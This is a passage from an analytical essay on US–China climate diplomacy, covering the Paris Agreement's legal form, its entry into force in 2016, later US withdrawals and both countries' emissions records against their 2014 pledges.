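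These accounts can be reconciled. If a drafter had put the wrong word into the file, the French could have read out the correction in good faith a few hours later. Even so, Nijar's group would have accepted a draft containing the binding duty, then lost that duty in a list of corrections. When Nijar objected, European delegates told him that Congress would not pass the agreement without the change. He replied that the United States should sort out its own problem with Congress.

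Stern says the Chinese were "actually very supportive" of the change. China belonged to Nijar's bloc, so it was helping the United States against the bloc's declared position.

### Whether the president could join alone

Stern told the Brookings audience that Paris did not need the Senate's advice and consent. He said the question depended on "what is actually in the text and also certain related factors".

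The case for an executive agreement starts from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. Most of the binding parts of Paris extend that treaty's duties to report emissions and run a national climate programme. Existing statutes gave the president further authority. The administration had written the Clean Power Plan, finalised in August 2015, under the Clean Air Act, so it could begin cutting power-station emissions without asking Congress for a new law. The emissions target itself was nonbinding, so the president could commit to it without anyone's consent.

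Paris contains legal duties as well as nonbinding targets. For those duties, the president had to rely on the convention, on statutes or on his own constitutional powers over foreign affairs. The law and policy site Just Security compared Paris with the Iran nuclear deal of the same year, for which the administration had also chosen a nonbinding form, but the comparison holds only for the targets.

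A senator who wanted a vote could reply that in 1992 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had recorded its understanding that any later decision to adopt targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate. The Paris Agreement calls for targets on a timetable from every country. The convention the Senate approved did not include the duty to file a new plan every five years indefinitely, or the expectation that each plan would exceed the last. The senator could also argue that the administration had chosen the agreement's form because it would lose a vote. Just Security made the same point, writing that neither two-thirds of the Senate nor majorities in both houses were inclined to support the agreement.

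The committee's 1992 statement is the strongest of these replies, but its strength depends on whether it covered targets that a country sets for itself and can legally miss. The Senate of 1992 was worried about *binding* targets, which the convention had deliberately avoided. On that reading, Obama's lawyers had the stronger argument once Article 4.4 said "should", but their case would have been much weaker if it had said "shall". The objection about motive is more political than legal, since a president is allowed to choose a weaker agreement because he can join it alone. But other governments would rely far more on the American target than on the American reporting duty, and no legislature had approved the target.

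### Paris and the Senate's two tests

The Byrd-Hagel Resolution covered agreements at Kyoto "or thereafter", so Paris fell within its terms, though the resolution was nonbinding and 18 years old. Its two tests were whether developing countries made commitments and whether the agreement would harm the US economy.

Paris passes the first test on its wording. Article 4.4 uses "should", so it mandates no new emission limits for the Annex I countries. "Shall" would have failed the test by giving rich countries a binding duty to cut emissions and China only a recommendation. Kerry, who had voted for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution in 1997, insisted in Paris on the change to "should" that kept the agreement consistent with the resolution.

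The duty to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" is arguably a mandated limit, and it binds China in the same words as the United States, which is more than Kyoto did. But the resolution required "specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries, and a duty to pursue measures is neither specific nor scheduled. If senators counted this duty as a commitment for rich countries, they would probably have to find it inadequate for China, and Paris would fail the resolution's test.

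Byrd had wanted binding goals for every country, including China. The Paris Agreement included China but did not make the goals binding. Stern told his audience that the familiar objections, such as "why should we act if China's not", had "really been addressed here". He was right about participation, but a senator who distrusted China's promises had little more than the reporting rules to rely on.

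On the second test, the agreement requires no specific cut, so it imposes no specific cost. The costs would come from domestic rules such as the Clean Power Plan, which the administration was pursuing anyway. Opponents could reply that Obama had adopted the rules partly to make the pledge credible, and the resolution gave no method for counting such costs. Because Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate, the resolution's request for a cost analysis never applied.

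### The price of the route

Someone at the Brookings event reminded Stern that the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War, and asked what a Republican president might do to the Paris agreement. Stern said that new administrations of both parties had long respected their predecessors' agreements, that leaving would do enormous damage to American foreign policy, and that he would be "stunned" if it happened. The next president, Donald Trump, announced a withdrawal in 2017.

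A president who can join an agreement with a signature and a deposit can generally leave it the same way. Article 28 of the Paris Agreement slows this down by letting a party give notice only three years after the agreement takes effect for it. Withdrawal takes effect a year later, so leaving under Article 28 takes at least four years, the length of a presidential term. But a country that leaves the 1992 convention also leaves Paris, and the United States could do that on a year's notice.

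A later president could have withdrawn from the Paris Agreement even if the Senate had approved it. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved that treaty. Senate approval would still have helped, because at least 67 senators, necessarily including some Republicans, would have had a stake in the agreement, and a president who wanted to leave would have had to defy them. But no such majority existed in 2015, so the realistic alternative to an agreement with a weak American commitment was one without the United States.

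The ease of leaving the agreement also affected the bargain with China. No clause releases one country if another leaves, so after an American withdrawal China would still have to file its plans and reports. But China sets its own targets, so it could respond by promising less next time. If the two countries' commitments depended on each other, it was only through the threat of such a response, which neither government wrote down.

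### Did the two governments unlock Paris?

In the White House's *United States-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), Obama and Xi called their joint leadership "a major contributor" to the Paris Agreement. Stern said at Brookings that the 2014 announcement had "electrified the climate world". Officials from both rich and poor countries told him they thought the Paris deal would happen when they saw it.

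The order of events is consistent with this but proves little. The European Union had agreed on a 40 percent cut by 2030 in October 2014, before the Beijing announcement, and IISD's *US China climate change commitments* quotes the UN's climate chief, Christiana Figueres, jointly welcoming the two. Other plans arrived through 2015, a handful at first and 47 by some point in the year, until 186 countries had submitted one. But at their 2013 conference in Warsaw, a year before Beijing, governments had invited all countries to prepare plans, so most would have sent something in 2015 anyway.

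A better test is whether the plans were stronger than they would otherwise have been. Stern cites the Climate Action Tracker, a research group, whose estimate of future warming fell from 3.6°C in October 2014 to 2.7°C a year later. As he describes them, though, the first figure was based on existing policies and the second on the new plans, so part of the fall reflects the difference between what governments were doing and what they promised. The later figure also includes the American, Chinese and European targets, so it cannot show how much the announcement influenced other countries. The Paris conference noted "with concern" that the plans would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, against the 40 billion needed for a 2°C limit.

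Parts of the agreement did not come from the two presidents. The Durban mandate of 2011 had already set the deadline and the principle that the agreement would apply to all countries, and Stern credits the EU with assembling the coalition of poorer countries that helped to obtain it. France sent its leaders to more than 140 countries before the conference, and Stern thought French commitment to a strong agreement made "a really big difference". The September statement mentions neither a five-year cycle nor a limit of 1.5°C. Island states demanded the 1.5°C goal, and the High Ambition Coalition, which Stern says grew to well over 100 countries, pressed for ambitious terms including five-yearly updates. The Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, played a leading part in the coalition. Cheaper wind and solar power also made it less costly for every government, including the Chinese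 and American ones, to promise cuts, so its effect is especially hard to separate from that of diplomacy.

The strongest evidence against the "unlocked" claim comes from October 2015. A month after the September statement, negotiators met for the last time before Paris, and Stern remembers the meeting as "very negative, very acrimonious". The developing countries' bloc united against much of what the United States wanted. The US–China understanding had not resolved the disagreements with other countries, and Stern responded by helping to revive the coalition of smaller countries.

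Some observers thought the agreement was coming anyway, and an analysis published by IISD (2015) described the conference as "perhaps destined to succeed". But Copenhagen had also had pledges from both governments, a deadline and many heads of state. One important difference was that in 2009 the Americans and Chinese arrived still disagreeing about legal form and outside review. By 2015 they had agreed on wording about differentiation and the purpose of reporting, and China helped to fix the verb in Article 4.4 when it threatened the agreement. France also managed the conference far better than Denmark had, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the US–China understanding.

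Stern says that under the consensus rule, a chair can declare a decision adopted over one objector but not over three or four. Either China or the United States could therefore almost certainly have blocked an agreement, and each had influence over a camp that could have done the same. Their cooperation was close to necessary for Paris but not sufficient. The strongest evidence that they removed an obstacle comes from Lima, where their phrase broke a specific deadlock within a month, though the two had done much to create that deadlock.

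## Joining Paris on the same day, 2016

The Paris Agreement was not yet binding when the conference adopted it in December 2015. Governments still had to sign it, approve it at home and deposit their documents with the UN Secretary-General, and negotiators had expected this to take years. Yeo (2016), in *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’*, explained for the climate news site Carbon Brief that the text contained no option for taking effect before 2020 until the next-to-last draft. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after the conference.

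### From the March statement to Hangzhou

On 31 March 2016, Obama and Xi announced their plans to join the Paris Agreement in the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2016). Both countries would sign on 22 April, the day it opened for signature, and then take "their respective domestic steps" to join "as early as possible this year". The presidents encouraged other governments to do the same. They did not promise to join on the same day, and neither made his country's entry conditional on the other's.

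In February the Supreme Court had temporarily blocked the Clean Power Plan, the main policy for meeting the US target, and Davenport (2016) reported doubts in the New York Times about whether the United States could keep its pledge. Xi went ahead with the announcement anyway, so China evidently did not insist on seeing the American policy in operation before it agreed to join.

Both countries signed on 22 April as planned. A group of mainly small island states ratified that same day, but their emissions were negligible.

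Obama signed the American document for joining the agreement on 29 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Paris Agreement* (2016). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the national legislature between its full sessions, decided for China. It approved the agreement on the morning of 3 September, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. and China Ratify Paris Agreement, Upping Pressure on Other Nations* (2016). That day, Obama and Xi handed their documents to UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon in Hangzhou, China, where leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, were due to meet the next day.

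The United States joined Paris with an instrument of *acceptance*, and China joined with an instrument of *ratification*. The two have the same effect in international law, and many news reports said that both countries had "ratified". In the United States, though, that word suggests that the Senate has consented. Obama had not asked for its consent, because his administration treated Paris as an executive agreement. Congress had not voted on the agreement, although a Chinese legislative body had.

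### The threshold in numbers

Article 21 of the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2015) required at least 55 parties to the 1992 convention to join before the agreement took effect, and together they had to account for at least 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. It would take effect on the thirtieth day after both conditions were met. Unlike Kyoto's threshold, the emissions threshold counted every country's emissions, and China had the largest share.

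The official emissions shares come from the UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* (2015), a table that the UN climate secretariat attached to the Paris decision. It gives China 20.09 percent, the United States 17.89, Russia 7.53, India 4.10 and Japan 3.79. The 28 countries then in the European Union together had 12.08 percent.

Under the threshold of 55 percent of emissions, countries needed a combined share above 45 percent to block the agreement from taking effect. China and the United States together had 37.98 percent, about 7 points too little. If both had refused to join, the remaining countries, with 62.02 percent, could still have reached the threshold, but not if others with more than about 7 percent had also stayed out.

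| Staying out | Share the others can reach | Can the agreement take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.1% | Yes |
| China | 79.9% | Yes |
| United States and China | 62.0% | Yes |
| United States, China and India | 57.9% | Yes |
| United States, China and Russia | 54.5% | No |
| United States, China, India and Japan | 54.1% | No |
| United States, China and the EU | 49.9% | No |

If both countries had stayed out, Russia alone could have kept the agreement from entering into force, because the remaining countries would have fallen half a percentage point short of the emissions threshold. Russia had been in a similar position after the American withdrawal from Kyoto, when other governments made concessions to get its ratification. Once China and the United States had joined Paris, holdouts needed more than 45 of the remaining 62 percentage points to block it, or almost three-quarters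 of everyone else's emissions. Russia announced that it would not hurry its ratification to catch up with other countries, and this time other governments did not have to offer it concessions.

These percentages are a legal convention and a poor measure of actual emissions. Article 21 used the latest figures each country had reported to the UN by the day the conference adopted the agreement. China's figure was from 2005, the US figure was from 2013, and a few countries' figures were from 1990. The table also leaves out emissions from forests and land use. The UNFCCC warns in a note that the total is not an accurate estimate of global emissions.

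Yeo compared the table with 2014 estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a research group, which put China at 27 percent and the United States at 15. On those figures the two would have had 42 percent, still too little to block the agreement, but the rest of the world would have had only 3 points to spare instead of 7. China's old data therefore understated both its power to hold up the agreement and how much its joining counted, so other countries had to supply about 4 points more.

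### What simultaneous deposit secured

Obama and Xi used *simultaneous deposit*, in which two states arrange to join a treaty on the same day so that neither goes first. Each government completes its own approval and keeps the signed document until the other is ready. Obama's signature on 29 August did not bind the United States, because nobody had yet given the document to the UN. If the Standing Committee had postponed its vote, Obama could have kept the document until it was ready.

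The threshold gave an early joiner some protection. Before the ceremony, 24 states with about 1 percent of emissions had joined. If the United States had joined alone that day, the total would have been 19 percent and the agreement would still not have bound it. But the rest of the world could have reached the threshold with only one of the two countries, which would then have been bound without the other. The United States and China ruled this out by joining together.

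The greater risk was probably political. The two governments had argued for two decades about who should act first, and an American president who joined alone would have faced the Senate's 1997 objections again. Xi could have faced a similar complaint, that China had bound itself to a treaty the United States might abandon, as it had Kyoto.

Simultaneous deposit protected each country only until the documents were handed over. The UN's formal notice of the Chinese deposit, *China* (United Nations, 2016), contains one declaration, which extends the agreement to Hong Kong and Macao and does not mention the United States. Article 27 of the Paris Agreement prohibits reservations, which are statements a state makes on joining to exclude or change a treaty's effect on it. Neither government could therefore have added a clause making its membership binding only while the other was bound.

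So the two countries' *entry* was mutually conditional in practice, but their continued membership and their emissions cuts were not.

The presidents used the occasion to press for two other agreements. One would phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, a goal they had shared since Sunnylands, and the other would limit emissions from international aviation. Governments had concluded both by early November, according to E&E News' *Deal takes force under cloud of U.S. election* (2016).

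### From 39 percent to 59 percent

After Hangzhou the agreement had 26 parties with 39.06 percent of emissions. Ban said at the ceremony that it needed another 29 countries with 16 percent, and that he hoped to get them before his term ended in December (United Nations 2016).

Different groups of countries could have supplied those 16 points. The World Resources Institute's *US and China Join Paris Agreement, Bringing it Much Closer* (2016) counted 31 more countries that had promised to join in 2016 or were extremely likely to, which would bring the total to 58.40 percent. A White House official quoted by the Congressional Research Service expected 35 more countries to join, including India, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and Argentina, for a total of almost 56 percent. Without India, the official's total would have fallen to about 52 percent, below the threshold.

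In a joint statement with the United States on 1 September, India supported bringing the agreement into force "as soon as possible" but did not promise to ratify it that year. It also opposed putting a deadline for ratification in the G20's closing statement. Inside Climate News thought money would be especially important in persuading India.

Thirty-one countries joined on 21 September at an event Ban hosted in New York, and the number of parties passed 55. The parties' combined share of emissions was still below 48 percent. India ratified on 2 October, which raised that share to 51.89 percent.

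Most commentators had expected the European Union to join in 2017, because its 28 members each had to complete its own procedures. On 30 September, the EU's environment ministers agreed that it could ratify before all of them had finished, and the European Parliament consented on 4 October. By then only seven members were ready. Harvey (2016), in *Paris Agreement Entry into Force Set to be Triggered this Week*, pointed out that it was unclear how much of the EU's 12.08 percent would count. Under Article 21, the EU's ratification document does not count in addition to those of its members. Harvey calculated that the seven alone would add 4.57 percentage points, enough to bring the agreement into force.

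| Date | New parties | Total parties | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 September | Mainly small states | 24 | 1.1% |
| 3 September | China, United States | 26 | 39.1% |
| 2 October | India, after 31 others on 21 September and a few more | 62 | 51.9% |
| 4 October | New Zealand | 63 | 52.1% |
| 5 October | EU and seven members, Canada, Bolivia, Nepal | 74 | 58.8% |

IISD (2016) reported a final total of 58.82 percent, which confirms that only the seven members' emissions counted. That total is the previous 52.11 percent plus 4.57 points from the seven members and 2.14 from Canada, Bolivia and Nepal. The UN announced on 5 October that both conditions had been met, and the agreement entered into force thirty days later.

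The total that day would have been 54.25 percent without the seven European countries and 54.72 percent without India, both just below the threshold. Several countries could therefore have delayed the agreement by a few weeks, but none could have blocked it, because other governments were about to join.

The EU also used a looser form of simultaneous deposit. The Council of the European Union (2016) told member states to try to deposit "simultaneously with the Union or as soon as possible thereafter". While China and the United States had each waited until the other was ready, the EU let its fastest members go ahead and relied on the rest to follow. This worked because the members had already agreed on a common policy and belonged to the same union.

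### Why countries hurried

China and the United States supplied 38 of the 55 percentage points of global emissions that the agreement needed to take effect. Russia had said it would not hurry to join. All other countries together accounted for 54.49 percent, so without Russia, the agreement could not have taken effect in 2016 unless China or the United States joined.

The two countries certainly meant their example to persuade others, but it is harder to say how far it did. Inside Climate News reported that the ceremony was timed to put as much pressure as possible on the G20, and Obama's adviser Brian Deese said that it should push other countries to join (Volcovici, Rascoe and colleagues, *U.S., China Ratify Paris Climate Agreement*, 2016). The UN credited the two countries with "providing the impetus" for others to finish their approvals quickly (United Nations, *Paris Climate Agreement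 to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016*, 2016).

But before Hangzhou, many governments had already decided to join. On the day of the ceremony, the World Resources Institute published a list of 31 likely joiners, based on official statements and completed domestic procedures. Argentina, Australia, Canada and Mexico had already promised to join that year. Some of these promises may have been responses to the joint statement of March, in which case the two presidents still deserve some credit, though less of it for the ceremony.

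The EU's change of plan is more likely to reflect their influence. Only parties can take decisions when the agreement's governing body meets, while other countries may only observe. If the threshold was met by 7 October, that body would hold its first meeting at the UN climate conference that opened in Marrakesh on 7 November. Once the threshold came within reach, the EU risked being only an observer there if it kept to its old timetable, while China, the United States and India took part. The EU's climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, promised that the EU would deposit its ratification by 5 October, two days before the cut-off. This explanation fits the dates, although Cañete did not give it as his reason. The risk also turned out to be smaller than it looked, since the French and Moroccan governments suggested suspending the first meeting so that every country could keep working on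 the unfinished rules.

The other obvious reason for haste was the US presidential election on 8 November. Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, had called global warming a hoax and vowed in May to "cancel" the agreement. Critics attributed the flurry of ratifications to the possibility that he would win, according to The Washington Times (2016). Supporters of the agreement said much the same. Brookings' *The United Nations to bring the Paris climate agreement into force early* (2016) lists the election among several reasons for the rush, and Hood's report for the news agency AFP, *Climate treaty ratified in race against the clock* (2016), also includes the prospect of a Trump presidency.

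The plan of 31 March came before Trump's vow, so the vow cannot have prompted it. Obama also had reason to hurry no matter who won the election, because he would leave office in January 2017 and could not be sure what his successor would do.

The election was a good reason to join in 2016, but the dates also suggest that the Marrakesh deadline better explains the deposits in the first week of October. For the agreement to be in force by the inauguration on 20 January, countries needed to meet the threshold by 21 December, so a government that cared only about the election could have waited another 11 weeks. According to Brookings, some negotiators would have preferred the agreement to take effect in December because that would have avoided procedural complications at the Marrakesh conference.

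Hood judged that the main impetus was a growing sense of urgency about the climate, in a year when every month so far had set a temperature record. That may explain why governments were willing to join, but not why a cluster of deposits came two days before a procedural deadline.

The influence of Hangzhou is also hard to separate from that of the election, because the election was probably one reason the Obama administration wanted an early joint deposit. On balance, the deposits made entry into force in 2016 possible, and the two deadlines gave other governments reasons not to wait until 2017.

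### The four-year exit

The election mattered because of Article 28, with its three-year wait before a party may give notice and the further year before it is out. For the United States, the delay ran as follows:

- 4 November 2016: the agreement enters into force.
- 4 November 2019: the United States may give notice.
- 4 November 2020: the earliest date on which it can be out under Article 28.

The three-year delay starts only when the agreement enters into force. A president who opposed the agreement and took office before then might have tried to take back the American acceptance before it became binding. The rush prevented this by starting the delay 11 weeks before the inauguration.

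Several commentators thought that the delay would outlast a one-term president. LSE (2016) considered it unlikely that Trump could complete a withdrawal within a single term, and Yeo wrote that another president would be in office by then unless Trump won a second term. This was slightly wrong, because a term that began on 20 January 2017 would end on 20 January 2021, 77 days after the earliest exit date. LSE was writing in early September, when entry into force seemed likely only by the end of 2017. Entry into force at any time that year after 20 January would have pushed the exit past the end of the term. Early entry into force protected the agreement from a new president in his first months, but it also gave him time to leave before his term ended.

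Lawyers told Fortune (2016) that Trump could leave sooner, within a year, by using legal short-cuts. Withdrawing from the 1992 convention, and so from Paris as well, would be one such short-cut. But the Senate had approved the convention, and leaving it would also cost the US its seat in all UN climate talks.

Article 28 delayed a country's withdrawal from the agreement but did not require it to keep its climate policies. According to the UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016), entry into force turned the plans that parties had submitted into formal NDCs, which countries could strengthen but not weaken. A president could still stop trying to meet the American target. Trump had said he would scrap the Environmental Protection Agency, which was responsible for carrying out many of the US commitments. Brookings warned that this would in effect nullify American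 participation, even while the United States remained a party. China would then be in an agreement with a country that still had to report its emissions but had stopped trying to cut them.

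## What became of the bargain after 2016

On 1 June 2017, less than seven months after the Paris Agreement took effect, President Trump announced that the United States would leave it. He said the country would stop carrying out the agreement at once and would negotiate to re-enter on fairer terms, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, an article in the American Journal of International Law. The United States has since left, rejoined and left again, while China has remained a party.

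### Two exits and a return

The Article 28 delay prevented Trump from giving formal notice for more than two years. In the meantime, his ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, sent a letter, which the UN circulated to other governments as *United States of America* (2017). She wrote that the United States would give notice as soon as it was eligible unless it found "suitable terms for reengagement". It found none, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day possible. The United Nations (2019) confirmed that the exit would take effect on 4 November 2020, which was the day after the election that Joe Biden won.

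Biden signed a one-sentence acceptance of the agreement on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, again without asking the Senate. The UN received it the same day, and the United States became a party again on 19 February (UN Climate Change, *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement*, 2021), after 107 days outside the agreement.

Leaving was much quicker after Trump returned to office. The three-year wait had restarted when the United States rejoined and had ended in February 2024, so only the year's notice remained. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025 in *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025), published in the Federal Register, and declared that the United States would treat it as effective immediately. The UN applied the treaty's one-year notice period and told governments in *United States of America* (2025) that the exit would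 take effect on 27 January 2026.

| Step | First Paris exit | Second Paris exit | Exit from the 1992 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's announcement or order | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 | 7 January 2026 |
| Notice to the UN | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
| Time from announcement to exit | 3 years 5 months | 1 year | Nearly 14 months |

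The rush to bring Paris into force in 2016 did nothing to slow Trump's second withdrawal.

### Leaving the convention itself

In January 2026 Trump went further, signing a memorandum directing the United States to leave 66 bodies, including the 1992 climate convention and the UN's climate science panel (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The UN received notice of withdrawal from the convention on 27 February (*United States of America*, 2026). No other country has ever announced that it would leave the convention.

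Obama and Biden relied on the UN climate convention to join Paris without the Senate (Associated Press, *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world*, 2026). Only parties to the convention can join Paris, so a future president who wanted to return would first have to rejoin the convention. Lawyers disagree about whether that would take a new two-thirds Senate vote.

Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) includes experts' views on whether the United States could rejoin the UNFCCC without a new Senate vote. Jean Galbraith of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, so a president could rejoin on that basis. Oona Hathaway of Yale thinks the case for this position is very strong. She points to the International Labour Organization, which the United States left in the 1970s and rejoined in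 1980 without congressional approval. Joanna Depledge, a historian of the Kyoto talks, believes the Senate would have to vote again and sees "no way back". Michael Gerrard of Columbia notes that no court has tested Galbraith's theory.

The law is also unsettled on whether a president may unilaterally withdraw from a treaty the Senate approved. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 1979. Sue Biniaz, a State Department lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, says presidents have withdrawn from treaties this way in practice and that most lawyers accept it. If she is right, the Senate's unanimous approval of the convention in 1992 does not stop Trump from leaving it.

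Before it gave notice, the United States had breached the convention by failing to report its emissions in 2025, and it had sent nobody to that year's talks. *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, a note by Gaffney and King (2026) of the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency released its inventory for 2023 only after a freedom of information request. They doubt that this administration will publish another. In Copenhagen the Americans had pressed China to let outsiders review its figures. By 2025 China was reporting under the Paris system, having filed its first report at the end of 2024.

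### Why China stayed in

China had two clear opportunities to treat an American exit as a release from its own promises, and took neither. In January 2017, three days before Trump's first inauguration, Xi told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries should stick to Paris instead of walking away. When Pompeo gave notice of the US withdrawal in 2019, China's foreign ministry said it "regrets" the decision. The same week, China and France issued a declaration calling the agreement "an irreversible process".

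In September 2020, six weeks before the first American exit took effect, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak *before* 2030, rather than "around 2030", as in the 2014 text. He also set a goal of carbon neutrality before 2060. That December he raised the 2030 goal for non-fossil energy from about 20 percent to about 25.

In September 2025, after the second American notice, China also pledged to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. This was its first commitment to reduce emissions at all, as Howe (2025) noted for Reuters, though nobody yet knows how high the peak will be. Xi also promised that non-fossil sources would supply more than 30 percent of China's energy by 2035.

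The two countries' commitments had always been legally separate, and China's conduct suggests that they were largely separate politically too. If China had made its 2014 pledge in exchange for the American one, it had reason to withdraw the pledge in 2017, when the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement. China kept the pledge, which fits better with Xie Zhenhua's 2014 statement that pressure at home counted for more than foreign demands.

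But staying in the Paris Agreement required little of China. It had written its own target and expected to meet it, and leaving would have damaged its standing with the developing countries it claimed to speak for. During Trump's first term, Chinese leaders could also reasonably expect the United States to rejoin, as it later did. A government can therefore stay in the agreement even if it cares a good deal about what the other government does.

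If China did respond to American withdrawals, it more likely did so by promising less than it otherwise would have. Its 2020 pledges are evidence against this, but its 2035 target is harder to interpret. Analysts had called for a cut of around 30 percent, and China pledged 7 to 10 percent. In late 2024 Biden had set an American target of 61 to 66 percent below 2005 levels by 2035. Trump then abandoned it, which removed any American pressure on China to aim higher. But Chinese planners tend to set climate targets they are confident of beating, so they might have chosen 7 to 10 percent anyway. I don't think the public record can show whether the American withdrawal lowered the target.

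There is little sign that mutual conditionality governed either country's policies after the ceremony in Hangzhou.

### The 2014 targets against the figures

The American target was to cut emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. Gaffney and King estimate that the United States achieved a cut of 18 percent, which missed the target by 8 to 10 percentage points, or roughly 520 to 650 million tonnes a year.

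| Pledge of November 2014 | Latest figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US: 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 18% below in 2025 (preliminary) | Missed |
| China: CO2 peak around 2030 | Roughly flat since March 2024 | On course, perhaps early |
| China: about 20% non-fossil energy by 2030 | Just under 20% in 2024 | All but reached six years early |

American emissions fell unevenly. Calculated from Gaffney and King's annual changes, they were about 13 percent below the 2005 level in 2019 and 22 percent below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The United States thus met its Copenhagen goal of a cut of about 17 percent by 2020, though the recession helped. The 2014 target required further cuts, but emissions in 2025 were about 6 percent higher than in 2020. Compared with 2019, a fairer baseline because it predates the pandemic, they were 6 percent lower.

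Trump's second withdrawal did not cause the United States to miss its 2025 target. Emissions rose by 2.4 percent in 2025, which Gaffney and King attribute mainly to a cold winter, growing demand for electricity and expensive natural gas, which led power companies to burn 13 percent more coal. They found no meaningful effect yet from the new administration's policies. Even if emissions had stayed at their 2024 level, they would have been only 20 percent below 2005.

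The policies will affect emissions more in later years. Rhodium's 2024 forecast put US emissions in 2035 at 38 to 56 percent below 2005 levels. A year later, after Congress had cut back clean energy tax credits and the administration had begun repealing regulations, the range was 26 to 35 percent. *Taking Stock 2026*, the firm's newest forecast (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), puts emissions in 2030 at 26 to 29 percent below 2005 levels. On that forecast, the United States will reach Obama's target about five years late.

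Myllyvirta (2026) reports in *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* that China's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 0.3 percent in 2025 and had been flat or falling since March 2024. They rose by 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell in the second, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026). Emissions may have peaked during this two-year plateau, but a year or two of fast growth in energy demand could still push them to a higher peak. Either outcome would satisfy China's promise to peak "around 2030".

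The pledge put no ceiling on emissions, though. By 2024 China was emitting roughly a fifth to a quarter more carbon dioxide than when Xi made the pledge, and about twice as much as in 2005. China is beating its target and the United States missed its own, but the US target was more demanding, so these results are a poor basis for ranking their efforts.

### How much of this the agreement caused

Much of the American fall in emissions came from coal, and it began before the two presidents announced anything. Coal-fired generation has shrunk by 64 percent since its peak in 2007, mostly because gas became cheap and later because wind and solar did. Obama's pledge rested on the Clean Power Plan, which never took effect. By about 2019, American power stations had still cut their carbon dioxide emissions by the amount the plan would have required for 2030.

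Technology costs also limit how far a hostile government can reverse the trend. Solar generation grew by 34 percent in 2025, the year of the second withdrawal notice, although some of the current building boom comes from developers rushing to claim tax credits before they expire.

China's results came mainly from its industrial policy and from a fall of about 90 percent in the price of solar panels during the 2010s, which that policy did much to cause. A long slump in construction has reduced demand for cement and steel. The recent fall in oil use came during a war with Iran that disrupted shipping and raised oil prices worldwide. None of these developments depended on the United States keeping its commitments.

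The agreement may have had a small effect. American negotiators persuaded China to publish its 20 percent energy goal, and a public goal gives officials and investors a minimum to plan for. Pledges by nearly 200 governments probably also enlarged the market for Chinese solar panels. But China passed its 2014 goals so easily that they cannot have constrained it for long, and the United States missed its own by a wide margin. I think the bilateral bargain had little direct effect on either country's emissions, though its indirect effect through prices is very uncertain.

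### Taiwan and the suspended talks

Kerry became Biden's climate envoy in 2021 and resumed talks with Xie. They issued a joint statement in April, after meeting in Shanghai, and a longer declaration at the Glasgow climate conference on 10 November. The two governments agreed in Glasgow to set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s and to publish their 2035 targets in 2025. China promised a national plan to limit methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that its targets had left out.

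The Americans wanted to keep climate separate from their other disputes with China. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had warned Kerry that September that this would not work, because an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too.

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Three days later China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, one of which suspended climate talks with the United States. Kerry protested that this punished the whole world, and developing countries most of all.

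This was a different kind of condition from the Senate's. China stopped its climate talks to retaliate for American actions unrelated to the climate. The talks suited that purpose because the Americans wanted them and China could stop them with little harm to itself. China left its own emissions targets in place.

The United States did not slow down either. On 7 August, two days after the suspension, the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, by 51 votes to 50. American climate policy at that moment depended on a single vote in the Senate rather than on China's actions.

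Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Bali that November. Kerry and Xie spent four days at Sunnylands in November 2023, and the two governments published the Sunnylands statement on the eve of another Biden–Xi meeting in California. In it, they supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also said their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, whereas China's 2014 pledge had covered only carbon dioxide. They agreed to start the working group they had announced in Glasgow two years earlier. China had published its methane plan a week before the statement, about a year late.

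The formal break lasted only three months, but the delay to the working group suggests that the damage lasted longer. It is hard to find any effect on emissions.

### The Senate and China's status, again

While the climate talks were suspended, the Senate returned to its 1997 complaint about developing countries' obligations as it considered the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The October 2016 amendment, which Obama and Xi had promoted, limits the use of HFCs. Rich countries must cut their use by 85 percent by 2036, while China must freeze its use from 2024 and cut it by 80 percent by 2045. China gets later dates because the Protocol classes it as a developing country.

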